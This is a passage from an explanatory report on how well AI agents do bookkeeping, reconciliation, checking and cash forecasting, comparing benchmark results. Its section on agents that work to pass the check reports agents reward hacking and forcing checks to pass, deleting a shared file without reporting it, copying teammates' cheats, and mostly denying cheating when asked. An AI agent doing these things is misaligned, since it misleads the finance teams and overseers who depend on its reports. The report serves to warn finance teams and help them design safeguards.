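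Different models also made the same mistake on some tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area in one new lease as the total for the whole business. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same kind of wrong cost variance, taken from the same source. A company that uses a second model to check the first can't assume the two will make different errors.

### Scores since July, and how accountants compare

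The best score on the accounting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* rose by about five points in two months, from Claude Fable 5's 56.4% in July to Claude Opus 5.5's 61.8% in late September, although each score has a margin of error of about four points. Claude Fable 5's score was the same in both months, which suggests that the tasks and the scoring hadn't changed. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.0% in September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

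By late November the top score was 71.5%. Mercor had by then cut the benchmark to 100 tasks and averaged scores over four attempts instead of three. The grader also penalises answers that hedge between several possibilities. The rise from 56.4% to 71.5% therefore reflects both better models and a different test, and removing 60 tasks could have moved the score in either direction. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

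These scores are better compared with what accountants achieve than with 100%. Mercor's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a small test in which 12 licensed CPAs, with an average of five and a half years' experience, worked through simplified versions of four of the month-end tasks without AI. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Each rubric point it met cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

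The result is remarkable, but the conditions were hard on the accountants. The task writers designed the tasks to trip up AI models, and overlooking a single number could lead to a very low score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the companies. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton also notes that the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as searching through files and following detailed instructions.

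The simplification also helped Claude Opus 5, which scored 54.5% on the full benchmark in September and got its perfect score only on the easier versions.

Experienced accountants can solve the full tasks. To check the tasks' quality, independent experts solved 20 they had never seen, using the same files, and their answers agreed with the official ones on 273 of 276 rubric points. This check doesn't provide a fair human score to compare with the models' scores, but it makes it unlikely that defective tasks caused most of the models' failures. An agent may well do better than a junior accountant working alone in an unfamiliar company and still produce work that a senior accountant would have to correct before closing the month.

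### High scores on short tasks

DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports much more favourable results, with two Gemini 4 models sharing the top score of 91.1%. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, runs every model three times on the same tasks, restoring the test company before each run. The model can look up accounts, suppliers and customers, and it saves its answer as a draft. Ordinary software then compares the draft with a reference answer.

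Most answers pass if they earn at least 80% of the marks, so an entry with a wrong detail can pass. A task counts towards the main score if the model passes it in at least two of the three runs. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the two leaders, passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three runs. Grok 4.7 fell further, from 88.1% on the main score to 74.3% for tasks passed in all three runs.

| Area | Tasks | Best score | Other results |
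|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction classification | 13 | 100%, by three models including Gemini 4 Argon | Generally one of the stronger areas |
| Journal entries | 13 | 100%, by Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | |
| Bank reconciliation | 12 | 100%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon 75%; Gemini 4 Carbon 66.7% |
| Accounts receivable (money owed by customers) | 12 | 91.7%, by Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 | Lowest score 33.3% |
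| Month-end close | 12 | 91.7%, by Kimi K3 | Gemini 4 Argon 83.3% |

Each area has only 12 or 13 tasks, so one task changes a score by about eight percentage points. The gap between 75% and 100% in bank reconciliation is three tasks, which isn't much of a basis for choosing a model. But the overall score isn't enough to choose an agent for reconciliations either, since the overall leader was not the best at that work. Difficulty also made a large difference, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing 94.6% of the tasks that DualEntry rates as easy and 64.3% of the hard ones.

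The scores are probably high mainly because the tasks supply most of the facts. In one task, the model is told that a $12,000 insurance premium covers 12 months and must write January's entry, so it only has to divide by twelve and choose the accounts. With the software subscription, the agent must first notice the service period below the total on the invoice. A reconciliation task gives the bank balance as $8,200, the ledger balance as $9,700 and a deposit on its way to the bank as $1,500, but in a real close most of the work is finding that deposit.

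The running times reflect this difference. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 18 seconds per task on DualEntry's test, while Claude Fable 5 took 22 minutes per attempt on APEX-Accounting. DualEntry's results are good evidence that current models can write a standard entry once they have the facts, but weak evidence that an agent can collect those facts and close the monthly books.

### Whether a finished product would do better

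Accounting software vendors object that a company never uses a model by itself. Digits argues that products differ mainly in the system around the model, including its controls and the context it builds up with every transaction and correction. Santiago Nestares, a co-founder of DualEntry, told Accounting Today that without controls and validation, errors can quickly spread through financial reports.

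The argument isn't only a sales pitch, though. *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) made a similar case after Penrose's test, that most industries lack the right tools and environments for agents. Moriarity, a developer, set out to show this by having Claude balance a small business's books, but conceded that the data was much easier to work with than Penrose's.

A real product can add context, such as the company's coding policy, last year's treatment of the same contract or a note from the previous close. It can also check the agent's work, for example by rejecting an entry that doesn't balance or that falls in a locked month. And it can use typed fields, which accept only one kind of value, so nobody can put text in a date field or choose an account that doesn't exist.

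APEX-Accounting partly tests this objection. Its main results come from a simple harness, but Mercor and Ramp also built a second one for comparison, modelled on the harness Ramp uses for its own accounting agents. The second harness offers only the tools a task needs, checks the inputs to each tool before running it and blocks repeated identical requests. It can also start additional agents to read several documents at once, but it changes records one at a time.

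The specialised harness raised the average score of eight models by 1.2 percentage points. Most of that came from Grok 4.5, which went from 40.8% to 48.3%. The other seven models gained 0.3 points on average, and two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, scored slightly lower with the harness than without it.

This is fairly strong evidence that better input checks wouldn't solve the problem. The agents usually failed by choosing a valid value for a bad reason, which a typed field doesn't prevent, and seldom by entering the wrong kind of value.

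The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of context. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point out that the comparison left out the memory, accounting skills, controls and connections to other systems in Ramp's complete product. Those could plausibly have prevented some of the failures. If the law firm's agent had started with a note of which client costs the firm could recover, it would have had a better chance of finding the $23,500. A rule against releasing a restricted donation without a document signed by the donor could have stopped the $15,000 entry. Extra instructions and tools also helped the best general model in Digits' test of account coding.

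But the agents in APEX-Accounting already had a lot of context in their files, and the best ones usually found it but then made mistakes applying it. More memory doesn't obviously help a model that calculates the right allocation and then changes it. A vendor who says the full product fixes this should be able to show results on the same kind of task, with every attempt counted.

The choice of tasks also makes the benchmark harder than ordinary bookkeeping. Models scored consistently high on the 599 candidate tasks the experts wrote, so Benchek and colleagues kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for three leading models. An agent given a typical company's whole list of month-end jobs would probably get a larger share right than these scores suggest. The researchers also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for clarification. In an office, an agent unsure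 about the donor's authorisation could ask somebody. The benchmark doesn't give credit for knowing when to ask, and it doesn't measure how often an agent would guess instead.

The benchmark is also easier than real work because it leaves out tax, multiple currencies and groups of companies that must combine their accounts, and because each task starts from books that experts have prepared. An agent therefore never has to work with its own mistakes from the month before. DualEntry's test has the same limitation because it restores the company to its starting state before each run. Neither benchmark can therefore show whether newer models avoid the decline over a year that Penrose found.

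A company could use its past records to test whether an agent's accuracy depends on monthly review. It would copy the books as they stood at the start of a year, let the agent close three months in a row without corrections, and compare each month with the figures its accountants finally approved. It would then repeat the test with an accountant correcting the books after each month. If the third month is much more accurate with corrections, the agent depends on the monthly review, and the company should include the review in the agent's cost.

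## Automatic checks and what they miss

Most of the mistakes described so far left the books in balance. Accounting software checks entries and balances automatically, and an agent's harness can run the same checks before accepting the agent's work. These checks take almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same data. But each one compares only a few things and misses errors anywhere else.

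### Six common checks

The most basic check is that debits equal credits. It catches an entry with a missing line or a mistyped amount on one side, but not an entry with the two sides swapped, which records a €500 refund from a supplier as a €500 payment.

Many entries that pass this check can still be wrong. In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* (2025), Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues had five small language models write entries in Beancount, a bookkeeping language whose software rejects entries that don't balance or that use unknown accounts. An expert reviewed 300 attempts. The software accepted only 57 of them, and 32 of those were wrong. The models are long out of date, but the check works the same way today.

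Comparing the ledger with the bank statement would catch the swapped refund. It also catches payments that the agent left out, recorded twice or entered with the wrong amount. It can't catch an unpaid invoice that the agent never found, because neither record includes it.

For goods, many companies compare the invoice with two other documents. The purchase order records what the company ordered and at what price, and the goods receipt records what arrived. If a company orders 100 chairs at €80 each, receives 90 and gets an invoice for 100, the software holds the invoice because of the €800 difference. But if the buyer had negotiated a price of €72 and nobody updated the order, an invoice at €80 can still pass the check, and the company overpays by €8 per chair. The check is also weaker for services such as software subscriptions, because there is no delivery to count and someone has to confirm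 that the company received the service.

A duplicate check flags invoices with the same supplier, number and amount. It catches an invoice that the supplier emailed twice, unless the agent misreads the number on one copy, for example as 1O7 (with a letter O) instead of 107. A rule that ignores the number would catch this too, but it would also flag every subscription that charges the same amount each month.

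In a ledger replay, ordinary software starts from the opening balances, applies every journal entry and compares the results with the reported balances. This catches a total that somebody typed over, or a summary that doesn't match the entries. It doesn't check whether the entries are right. If the agent posts the whole €12,000 subscription as a January cost, the replay reproduces that mistake.

Finally, software can flag unusual changes by comparing each account with earlier months or with the budget. It would catch the cost of a design tool suddenly being booked as travel, but it misses changes that should have happened and didn't. If the rent rises by 5% in June and the agent repeats May's entry, the account looks normal.

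The checks cover some of each other's gaps, so a company should run all of them. But adding ever more rules doesn't close the remaining gaps. For *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took the published accounts of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 altered copies, each with one wrong number. A program with 15 fixed rules never flagged a correct set of accounts, but it caught only 52.8% of the errors. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a profit figure that appears in both, but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year. At the strictest setting, the size of an error hardly mattered, because detection depended on whether a rule covered that number.

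With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the extra rules assumed that the visible lines added up to a total, but the statements left out other items included in that total. Fixed rules work best where two figures must always agree, which isn't the case for many accounting questions.

### Right entries and a wrong balance sheet

Ledger replay is the check with the most detailed evidence on language models. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models 710 bundles of documents from invented businesses in eight industries. The bundles ranged from about 8 documents in the easiest to 35 in the hardest, and included invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant papers. Each model also received the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. People wrote the scenarios and accounting rules, and ordinary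 software used them to generate the documents and the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 bundles and rejected none.

In 480 of the bundles, the documents agreed with each other. For each one, the model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce the final balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes. In one bundle, a manufacturer received an invoice for £37,480.16, worth $49,601.24 at that day's exchange rate, and later paid $51,422.78 to settle it. The model had to connect four documents and record the $1,821.54 difference as a currency loss.

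Tumpati and colleagues scored two versions of each balance sheet against the correct answer. The model reported one, and a ledger replay produced the other from the model's entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet correct after replay | Difference in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | +4.0 | 40% |
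| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | +31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | +40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | +26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | +29.0 | 94% |

Four models therefore often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. After writing the entries, a model still has to total each account. If nine entries affect the bank account, it has to add each amount to the opening balance or subtract it. Each section of the balance sheet must match to the cent, so one mistake makes it wrong. When Tumpati and colleagues offered the models a calculator and a search tool, they rarely used them.

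The two models without a large gap show the limits of a replay. GPT-5's reported balance sheets mostly agreed with its own entries, so a replay would have flagged few of them, yet more than half of the balance sheets were wrong. Grok 4.3 wrote only 40% of the expected entries, but its totals matched the entries it had written, and a replay can't detect entries that were never written.

Harder accounting reduced accuracy more than extra documents did. Gemini 3 Flash reported the right balance sheet for about nine in ten of the easiest bundles and almost none of the hardest. When a bundle involved foreign currency, no model got the balance sheet right more than 8% of the time, even after replay.

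All six models are now old. OpenAI's GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Tumpati and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so 46.5% isn't a good estimate of a current agent's score. A company doesn't need to wait for a model that adds up reliably, because its accounting software already calculates the balance sheet from the entries. It should use the software's totals and never copy a total from an agent's summary.

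### Right entries and the wrong documents

An entry can have the right accounts and amount but cite the wrong evidence. Gemini 3 Flash did this in 52% of its otherwise correct entries on the smaller set of 143 bundles. It matched 57% of the expected entries when Tumpati and colleagues ignored the citations, but only 5% of its answers were right when they required the balance sheet, entries and citations all to match.

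Removing the irrelevant documents reduced the share of wrong citations by 26.4 percentage points, while stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced it by 1.4 points. The model evidently had trouble telling similar documents apart, which is a common problem in folders of similar records, such as twelve electricity bills from the same supplier.

Most of the six checks don't cover the citation, so the mistake stays hidden until someone tries to trace the entry back to its evidence. Ordinary software could catch some of these errors by comparing the supplier, date and amount on the cited document with those in the entry. The comparison would miss the error when two monthly invoices have the same amount and the agent also takes the date from the wrong one.

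### Showing a model its own discrepancies

In the other 230 bundles, the documents contradicted each other. For example, a supplier charged no sales tax because the customer had an exemption certificate, but the certificate had expired. The right answer was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet.

The six models reported some contradiction in 80% of attempts and identified the right kind in 72%. When a bank statement's closing balance didn't follow from its transactions, they identified the problem in 98% of attempts. But they identified only 23% of unsupported claims to recover tax on purchases. To check these claims, a model has to judge whether the evidence justifies them, which it can't do from the amounts alone.

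Tumpati and colleagues then tested whether a replay could help models correct themselves. After a model answered, software replayed its entries and sent back any differences between the results and the figures the model had reported. For example, the model might have reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries gave $51,300. The software didn't reveal the correct answer, and the model could revise its work only once.

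The feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also worked much better than picking the best of several attempts. In 45 cases, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the right entries but reported the wrong balance sheet. One revision based on the feedback fixed 38 of these, while using the ledger to choose among three fresh attempts fixed 13.

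But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictory documents. Accuracy on those bundles fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the falls amount to three, four and twelve bundles. Gemini's could be chance, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's balance-sheet score slightly further, but its detection rate for contradictions was 21.7 points lower than with no feedback.

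The likely reason is that the feedback listed only differences between balances. A model that hadn't yet reported the contradiction received a list of numbers to make match, and nothing prompted it to check whether the documents could be reconciled at all.

A finance team can get most of the benefit without this drawback. If ordinary software calculates the balance sheet, the agent has no reported total to correct. The harness can also prompt the agent to check for contradictions in a separate step, before it sees any balances, and stop the work if it finds one. Newer models may handle the feedback better, which a company can easily test by adding a few contradictory documents to an old month's files.

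### Agents that work to pass the check

An agent that sees a failed check can fix the cause, or it can force the check to pass, as some models did in AccountingBench. Forcing a pass is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting how the work is graded.

The best current comparison of models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

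| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. An accounting agent told to clear old unmatched items might similarly write off money that a customer still owes.

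These cheating rates don't transfer directly to bookkeeping, and they are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Still, the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. The rates also don't track accounting skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest cheating rate here, yet it was the only model to get every journal entry right in DualEntry's test. A company that chooses a model by its accounting score alone could pick one that often cheats when it can't complete a task honestly.

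The wording of instructions can also affect how often agents cheat on automatic checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents were allowed to report the fault but not to write code just to satisfy the test. When the instructions added that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

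A month-end close can create the same situation. Suppose a company's software lets the agent finish only when the ledger and bank statement match exactly, but the document that explains a €600 difference is missing. An honest agent can't finish. The company should let it finish with the €600 listed as unexplained, and tell it so in its instructions. The company can also run some checks after the agent has stopped, so that the agent can't adjust its entries to satisfy them.

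An agent can also learn to cheat from past entries. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. These were programming tasks, and the rates differed by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 never cheating. But bookkeeping agents look up earlier entries to learn a company's habits, and a forced entry in a closed month looks like accepted practice. Correcting a forced entry in the ledger may not stop an agent from copying it, so the company should also keep such entries out of the examples it gives the agent.

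Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Listing every entry the agent made after a check failed is better, because any entry made to force the check to pass has to be among them.

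### Using a second model as a checker

Fixed rules can't determine whether a contract makes a cost recoverable or whether an invoice belongs under marketing. A second language model can at least attempt these judgments, and it costs less than an accountant. Tests of language models as checkers have had mixed results.

In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial statements together with the transactions behind them. Both models recognised every correct statement and flagged all 150 sampled statements that contained a single error. GPT-4 found the line containing the error in 74% of cases, but it completed the whole audit in only 4.1%, partly because it also had to cite the right accounting standard and reproduce a corrected table almost exactly. Both models are very old now, but a checker can still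 be useful for finding suspicious entries even if nobody should let it correct them.

Panda's more recent test had less encouraging results on false alarms. It gave models 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with one altered number. Nine of the 14 models with complete results flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts. Seven of these, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, correct or altered, so their perfect record on the altered accounts doesn't show that they can tell the two apart.

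The models' arithmetic was usually correct. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Panda used only one main prompt, a checklist that encouraged this kind of addition, so a better prompt might have prevented many of the false alarms.

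Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors with no false alarms, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything. Some of the altered numbers were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement of whole millions. After Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. A newer or generally stronger model isn't automatically a better checker, so a company needs to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

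False alarms matter because most entries are right. Suppose an agent posts 1,000 entries and 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct entries produces 212 warnings, of which only 16 are real. If it flags 1% of the correct entries instead, it produces about 26 warnings, including the same 16 real ones. A finance team will probably read 26 warnings carefully, but not 212. Tests of a checker therefore need to include many correct entries as well as planted errors.

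### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 entries wrong, and a second model used as a checker catches 90% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, one wrong entry remains on average. But if the checker misunderstands five of the ten cases in the same way as the agent, it passes all five and catches 90% of the other five, which leaves 5.5 wrong entries on average. The checker then removes less than half of the errors, even though it catches 90% when tested on unrelated mistakes.

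Different models often make the same errors. The seven models that flagged everything in Panda's test came from four developers and gave identical answers on all 105 sets of accounts, so a vote among them would be no more informative than asking one. Leading models from different developers also shared errors in the month-end tests by Mercor and Ramp. Even a very different model can't make up for missing evidence. If nobody saved the contract that grants a rebate, neither the agent nor the checker can detect the rebate.

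A company can keep the checker from simply following the agent's explanation by giving it the documents without the agent's answer. The checker codes the transaction itself, and ordinary software compares the two results. Disagreements are useful warnings, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both models can misread the documents in the same way.

Checkers can do much better with a narrow question and a clear rule. In bookkeeping, "Does a document signed by the donor authorise this release?" is likely to work better than "Are these accounts correct?". In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer didn't stop agents from trying. After seeing a cheat in the shared record, 59 of 172 agents cheated too, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, so the company still has to block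 the entry.

### Calculations for ordinary code

Ordinary code is better than a second model for checking a sum, because it can do the sum correctly every time. Code should handle anything with a fixed formula or an exact comparison, such as adding up accounts, replaying the ledger, verifying an IBAN's check digits and comparing an invoice with an order. The agent should find the facts and decide which treatment applies.

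| Task | What the agent works out | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual subscription | Service period and account | Calculates each monthly cost and checks that the prepaid balance ends at zero |
| Invoice in foreign currency | Which documents belong together and which date applies | Looks up the exchange rate, converts the amount and calculates the gain or loss |
| Bank reconciliation | Why an item has no match | Finds exact matches and calculates the remaining difference |
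| VAT return | Tax treatment of each purchase | Calculates the tax and adds up the return |
| Electricity accrual | Which month the cost belongs to and what to base the estimate on | Applies the formula and clears the estimate when the bill arrives |

This division would have removed the gap between reported and replayed balance sheets in FinBalance, but it would have helped little in the month-end tests, where calculation was rarely the problem.

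Code also makes a wrong fact look precise. If the agent reads the subscription's service period as one month instead of twelve, the code will charge the whole €12,000 to January and confirm that the prepaid balance is zero. A reviewer should compare the service period with the invoice, because recalculating the figures will not reveal the error.

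## Forecasting cash

A cash forecast is harder to check than a ledger because the bank statement that would confirm it doesn't exist yet. An agent can start from correct books, add everything up correctly and still be wrong about when a customer will pay. People find forecasting difficult too, and it gives finance teams more trouble than reconciliation does, according to PYMNTS's *62% of Finance Leaders Struggle to Keep Cash Flow Forecasts on Track* (2026).

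Forecasting cash involves three jobs. The first is predicting how much money will come in and go out, and when. The second is building a spreadsheet that turns those predictions into balances and updates them when an assumption changes. The third is deciding what to do if the balances show a shortage, such as chasing a customer for payment or borrowing. An agent may be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, so a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

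### Direct and indirect forecasts

A direct forecast lists the receipts and payments that a company expects in each period. Companies often prepare one by week for the next 13 weeks, which is a quarter of a year. For each week:

closing cash = opening cash + receipts − payments

To prepare a direct cash forecast, an agent estimates when each customer will pay its open invoices, then adds wages, rent, taxes, loan payments and supplier bills on the dates they fall due. Dates matter more than accounts here, because a misread due date puts a payment in the wrong week, while coding a design tool expense to the wrong account leaves the forecast unchanged.

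An indirect forecast starts from projected profit and adjusts it for everything that makes profit differ from cash. The agent adds back costs that involve no payment, such as equipment's gradual loss in value. It subtracts any increase in unpaid customer invoices, stock and prepaid expenses, and adds any increase in debts to suppliers. It then adds new loans and subtracts loan repayments and equipment purchases. For the €12,000 software subscription, January's profit falls by €1,000, prepaid expenses rise by €11,000 and the VAT to reclaim rises by €2,400. Cash therefore falls by €14,400, the same figure as in a direct forecast.

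The indirect method suits plans for a year or more, because nobody can list individual payments that far ahead. But it usually gives only month-end balances, so it can miss a shortage that starts on the 12th and ends on the 20th. A company can prepare a direct and an indirect forecast for the same quarter and have the agent explain the difference, which may reveal a tax payment or loan instalment missing from one of them.

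### One late customer

Suppose a company starts the week with €120,000 in the bank. It expects €80,000 from customers, including €60,000 from one of them, and must pay €150,000 in wages and bills. The forecast for the end of the week is €50,000. The table shows what happens if the large customer pays a week late.

| | Customer pays on time | Customer pays a week late |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: opening cash | €120,000 | €120,000 |
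| Receipts | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| Payments | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Week 1: closing cash | €50,000 | −€10,000 |
| Week 2: receipts | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Payments | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Week 2: closing cash | €30,000 | €30,000 |

Because of the late payment, the company can't pay everyone in week one without an overdraft. By the end of week two, the delay no longer makes a difference.

A single forecast figure can hide this risk even if it is a sensible average. If the customer pays late one time in five, the average closing balance for week one is 0.8 × €50,000 + 0.2 × (−€10,000) = €38,000. That looks safe, but the actual balance will be either €50,000 or −€10,000, and there is a 20% chance that the company runs out of money.

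A forecast range of −€10,000 to €50,000 shows that a cash shortage is possible. A stated assumption, such as "this customer pays its €60,000 invoice by Friday", is more useful because the finance team can act on it by phoning the customer or arranging an overdraft in advance. If the forecast is wrong, the team can also see which assumption failed.

Language models may have an advantage over formulas in forecasting cash because they can read an email in which a customer disputes an invoice. They can also misread it, so the forecast should link each important assumption to its source.

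### Measuring the error

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) compares the total size of the errors with the total of the actual amounts:

WAPE = sum of |actual − forecast| ÷ sum of |actual|

In the example, the company forecast receipts of €80,000 for the first week and €40,000 for the second, but received €20,000 and €100,000. The forecast was off by €60,000 each week, so the errors total €120,000. Actual receipts also total €120,000, so WAPE is 100%. If the company treats the two weeks as one period, the error is zero. An accuracy figure from a vendor means little unless the vendor also gives the length of the period.

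Researchers often report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) instead, which averages the percentage errors from each period. Here the two errors are 300% and 60%, so the MAPE is 180%. The first error is so large because the company received so little that week, and a percentage error can't be calculated for a week without receipts. WAPE is usually better for uneven cash flows, but it also becomes unstable for net cash flow, which can be close to zero, so it is safer to measure receipts and payments separately.

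Both measures treat a forecast that is €60,000 too high as no better or worse than one that is €60,000 too low. The two errors aren't equally bad for a company near its overdraft limit, so it should also count the shortages the forecast missed.

Interval coverage is the share of actual results that fall inside the forecast range. If an agent gives 80% ranges for 13 weeks, about ten results should fall inside them. If only six do, the ranges are probably too narrow. An agent could reach full coverage by giving very wide ranges, so a fair comparison also includes their width.

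A company can test an agent's forecasts against its own past, a method called back-testing. It picks an earlier date, hides everything recorded later, has the agent forecast the next 13 weeks and compares the result with what happened. Then it moves the date forward and repeats the test. The hidden material must include later emails and late entries. If a bookkeeper posted a March invoice on 8 April, an agent forecasting from 31 March shouldn't see it.

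The company should run the same test on a simple baseline, such as one that assumes every customer pays as late as last time and regular bills repeat. If the agent has a weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) of 18% and the baseline has 17%, the agent has not improved the forecast, even if its explanations sound good.

### Statistical methods, pretrained models and language models

Three kinds of tool can forecast cash flow. Statistical methods such as ARIMA fit a formula to a company's own past figures. Pretrained time-series models are neural networks trained on many other series, and they can forecast a new one without further training. Language models can estimate the figures directly or write code that runs one of the other methods. Very little public evidence compares the three on the cash flows of real companies.

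In the closest study, *Financial Management System for SMEs*, Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) built a forecasting system for a start-up that serves freelancers. The system forecasts each kind of income and expense separately, much as a direct forecast does. They compared it with ARIMA and two other standard methods, Prophet and support vector regression.

With nine months of history and three to predict, their method had a mean absolute percentage error of 13.1%, against 14.2% to 19.6% for the other methods. With six months of history and six to predict, its error was 9.4% and ARIMA's was 10.7%. The gap was much larger with only one month of history, when their method had an error of 11.9% and both Prophet and support vector regression were above 150%. A list of known projects and bills is evidently much more useful than a trend when there is hardly any history to fit.

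However, Małkus and colleagues had so little real cash-flow data that they ran this test on 1,000 simulated freelancers. The simulation generated work in projects, and their system also organises its forecasts by project, so the test probably favoured their method. One of the system's rules also looks questionable. For irregular income, it generally uses the larger of the past average and the planned amount. They describe this as conservative, but the larger figure is the optimistic one for income.

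The test of late-payment prediction used 297 real invoices from 60 customers, half of whom had just one or two invoices. The best methods reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. On a public set of 2,466 invoices, the best result was 0.72. Software may therefore have little chance of predicting the one late payment that matters most to a small company, and phoning the customer could be more useful than a better model.

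For pretrained models, the most relevant results come from *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025), which includes withdrawals from cash machines and a standard set of monthly business and economic series. At one forecast horizon, errors relative to repeating the last known value were:

| Method | Daily withdrawals | Weekly withdrawals | Monthly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
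| Repeat the value from the previous season | 0.455 | 0.913 | 1.132 |
| Combination of statistical methods | 0.365 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Chronos (Amazon, pretrained) | 0.336 | 0.868 | 0.800 |
| TimesFM2 (Google, pretrained) | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.749 |
| Lag-Llama (pretrained) | 0.749 | 1.055 | 1.500 |

The best pretrained model beat the statistical combination each time, but only by 2% to 8%. On daily withdrawals, a simple seasonal rule already removed more than half of the error. On the same withdrawals, TimesFM2's forecast ranges were about 18% narrower than the statistical combination's, with nearly the same coverage (97.7% against 98.6%).

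Cash machines are an easy case because thousands of people withdrawing money independently produce a steady pattern, which a company that depends on three large customers doesn't have. Other tests resemble company cash flows even less. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), for example, covers share prices and interest rates. In one of its comparisons, adding a different class of series to the input didn't improve the forecasts, so more data doesn't always help.

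Published scores may also overstate the accuracy of pretrained models, because the test data may have been in their training data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a study of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from all the models' training data, and an overlap of just 0.1% could shift the measured error by 8 to 29 percentage points. *Foundation or Formula?* avoids the problem by using newly generated series, but these aren't company cash flows either. A company's private ledger is probably not in a pretrained model's training data, which is another reason to back-test on it.

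The evidence on language models is weaker still and comes from a simulated company. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a software start-up and forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much lower errors than three weaker models. But the agents also decided what the company spent, so they could partly make their own forecasts come true. Control over spending does not help an agent predict when another company's customers will pay.

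### Agents in charge of a company's money

Finance teams use generative AI but do not let it manage cash by itself, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026). Two long simulations support that caution, at least for the models tested.

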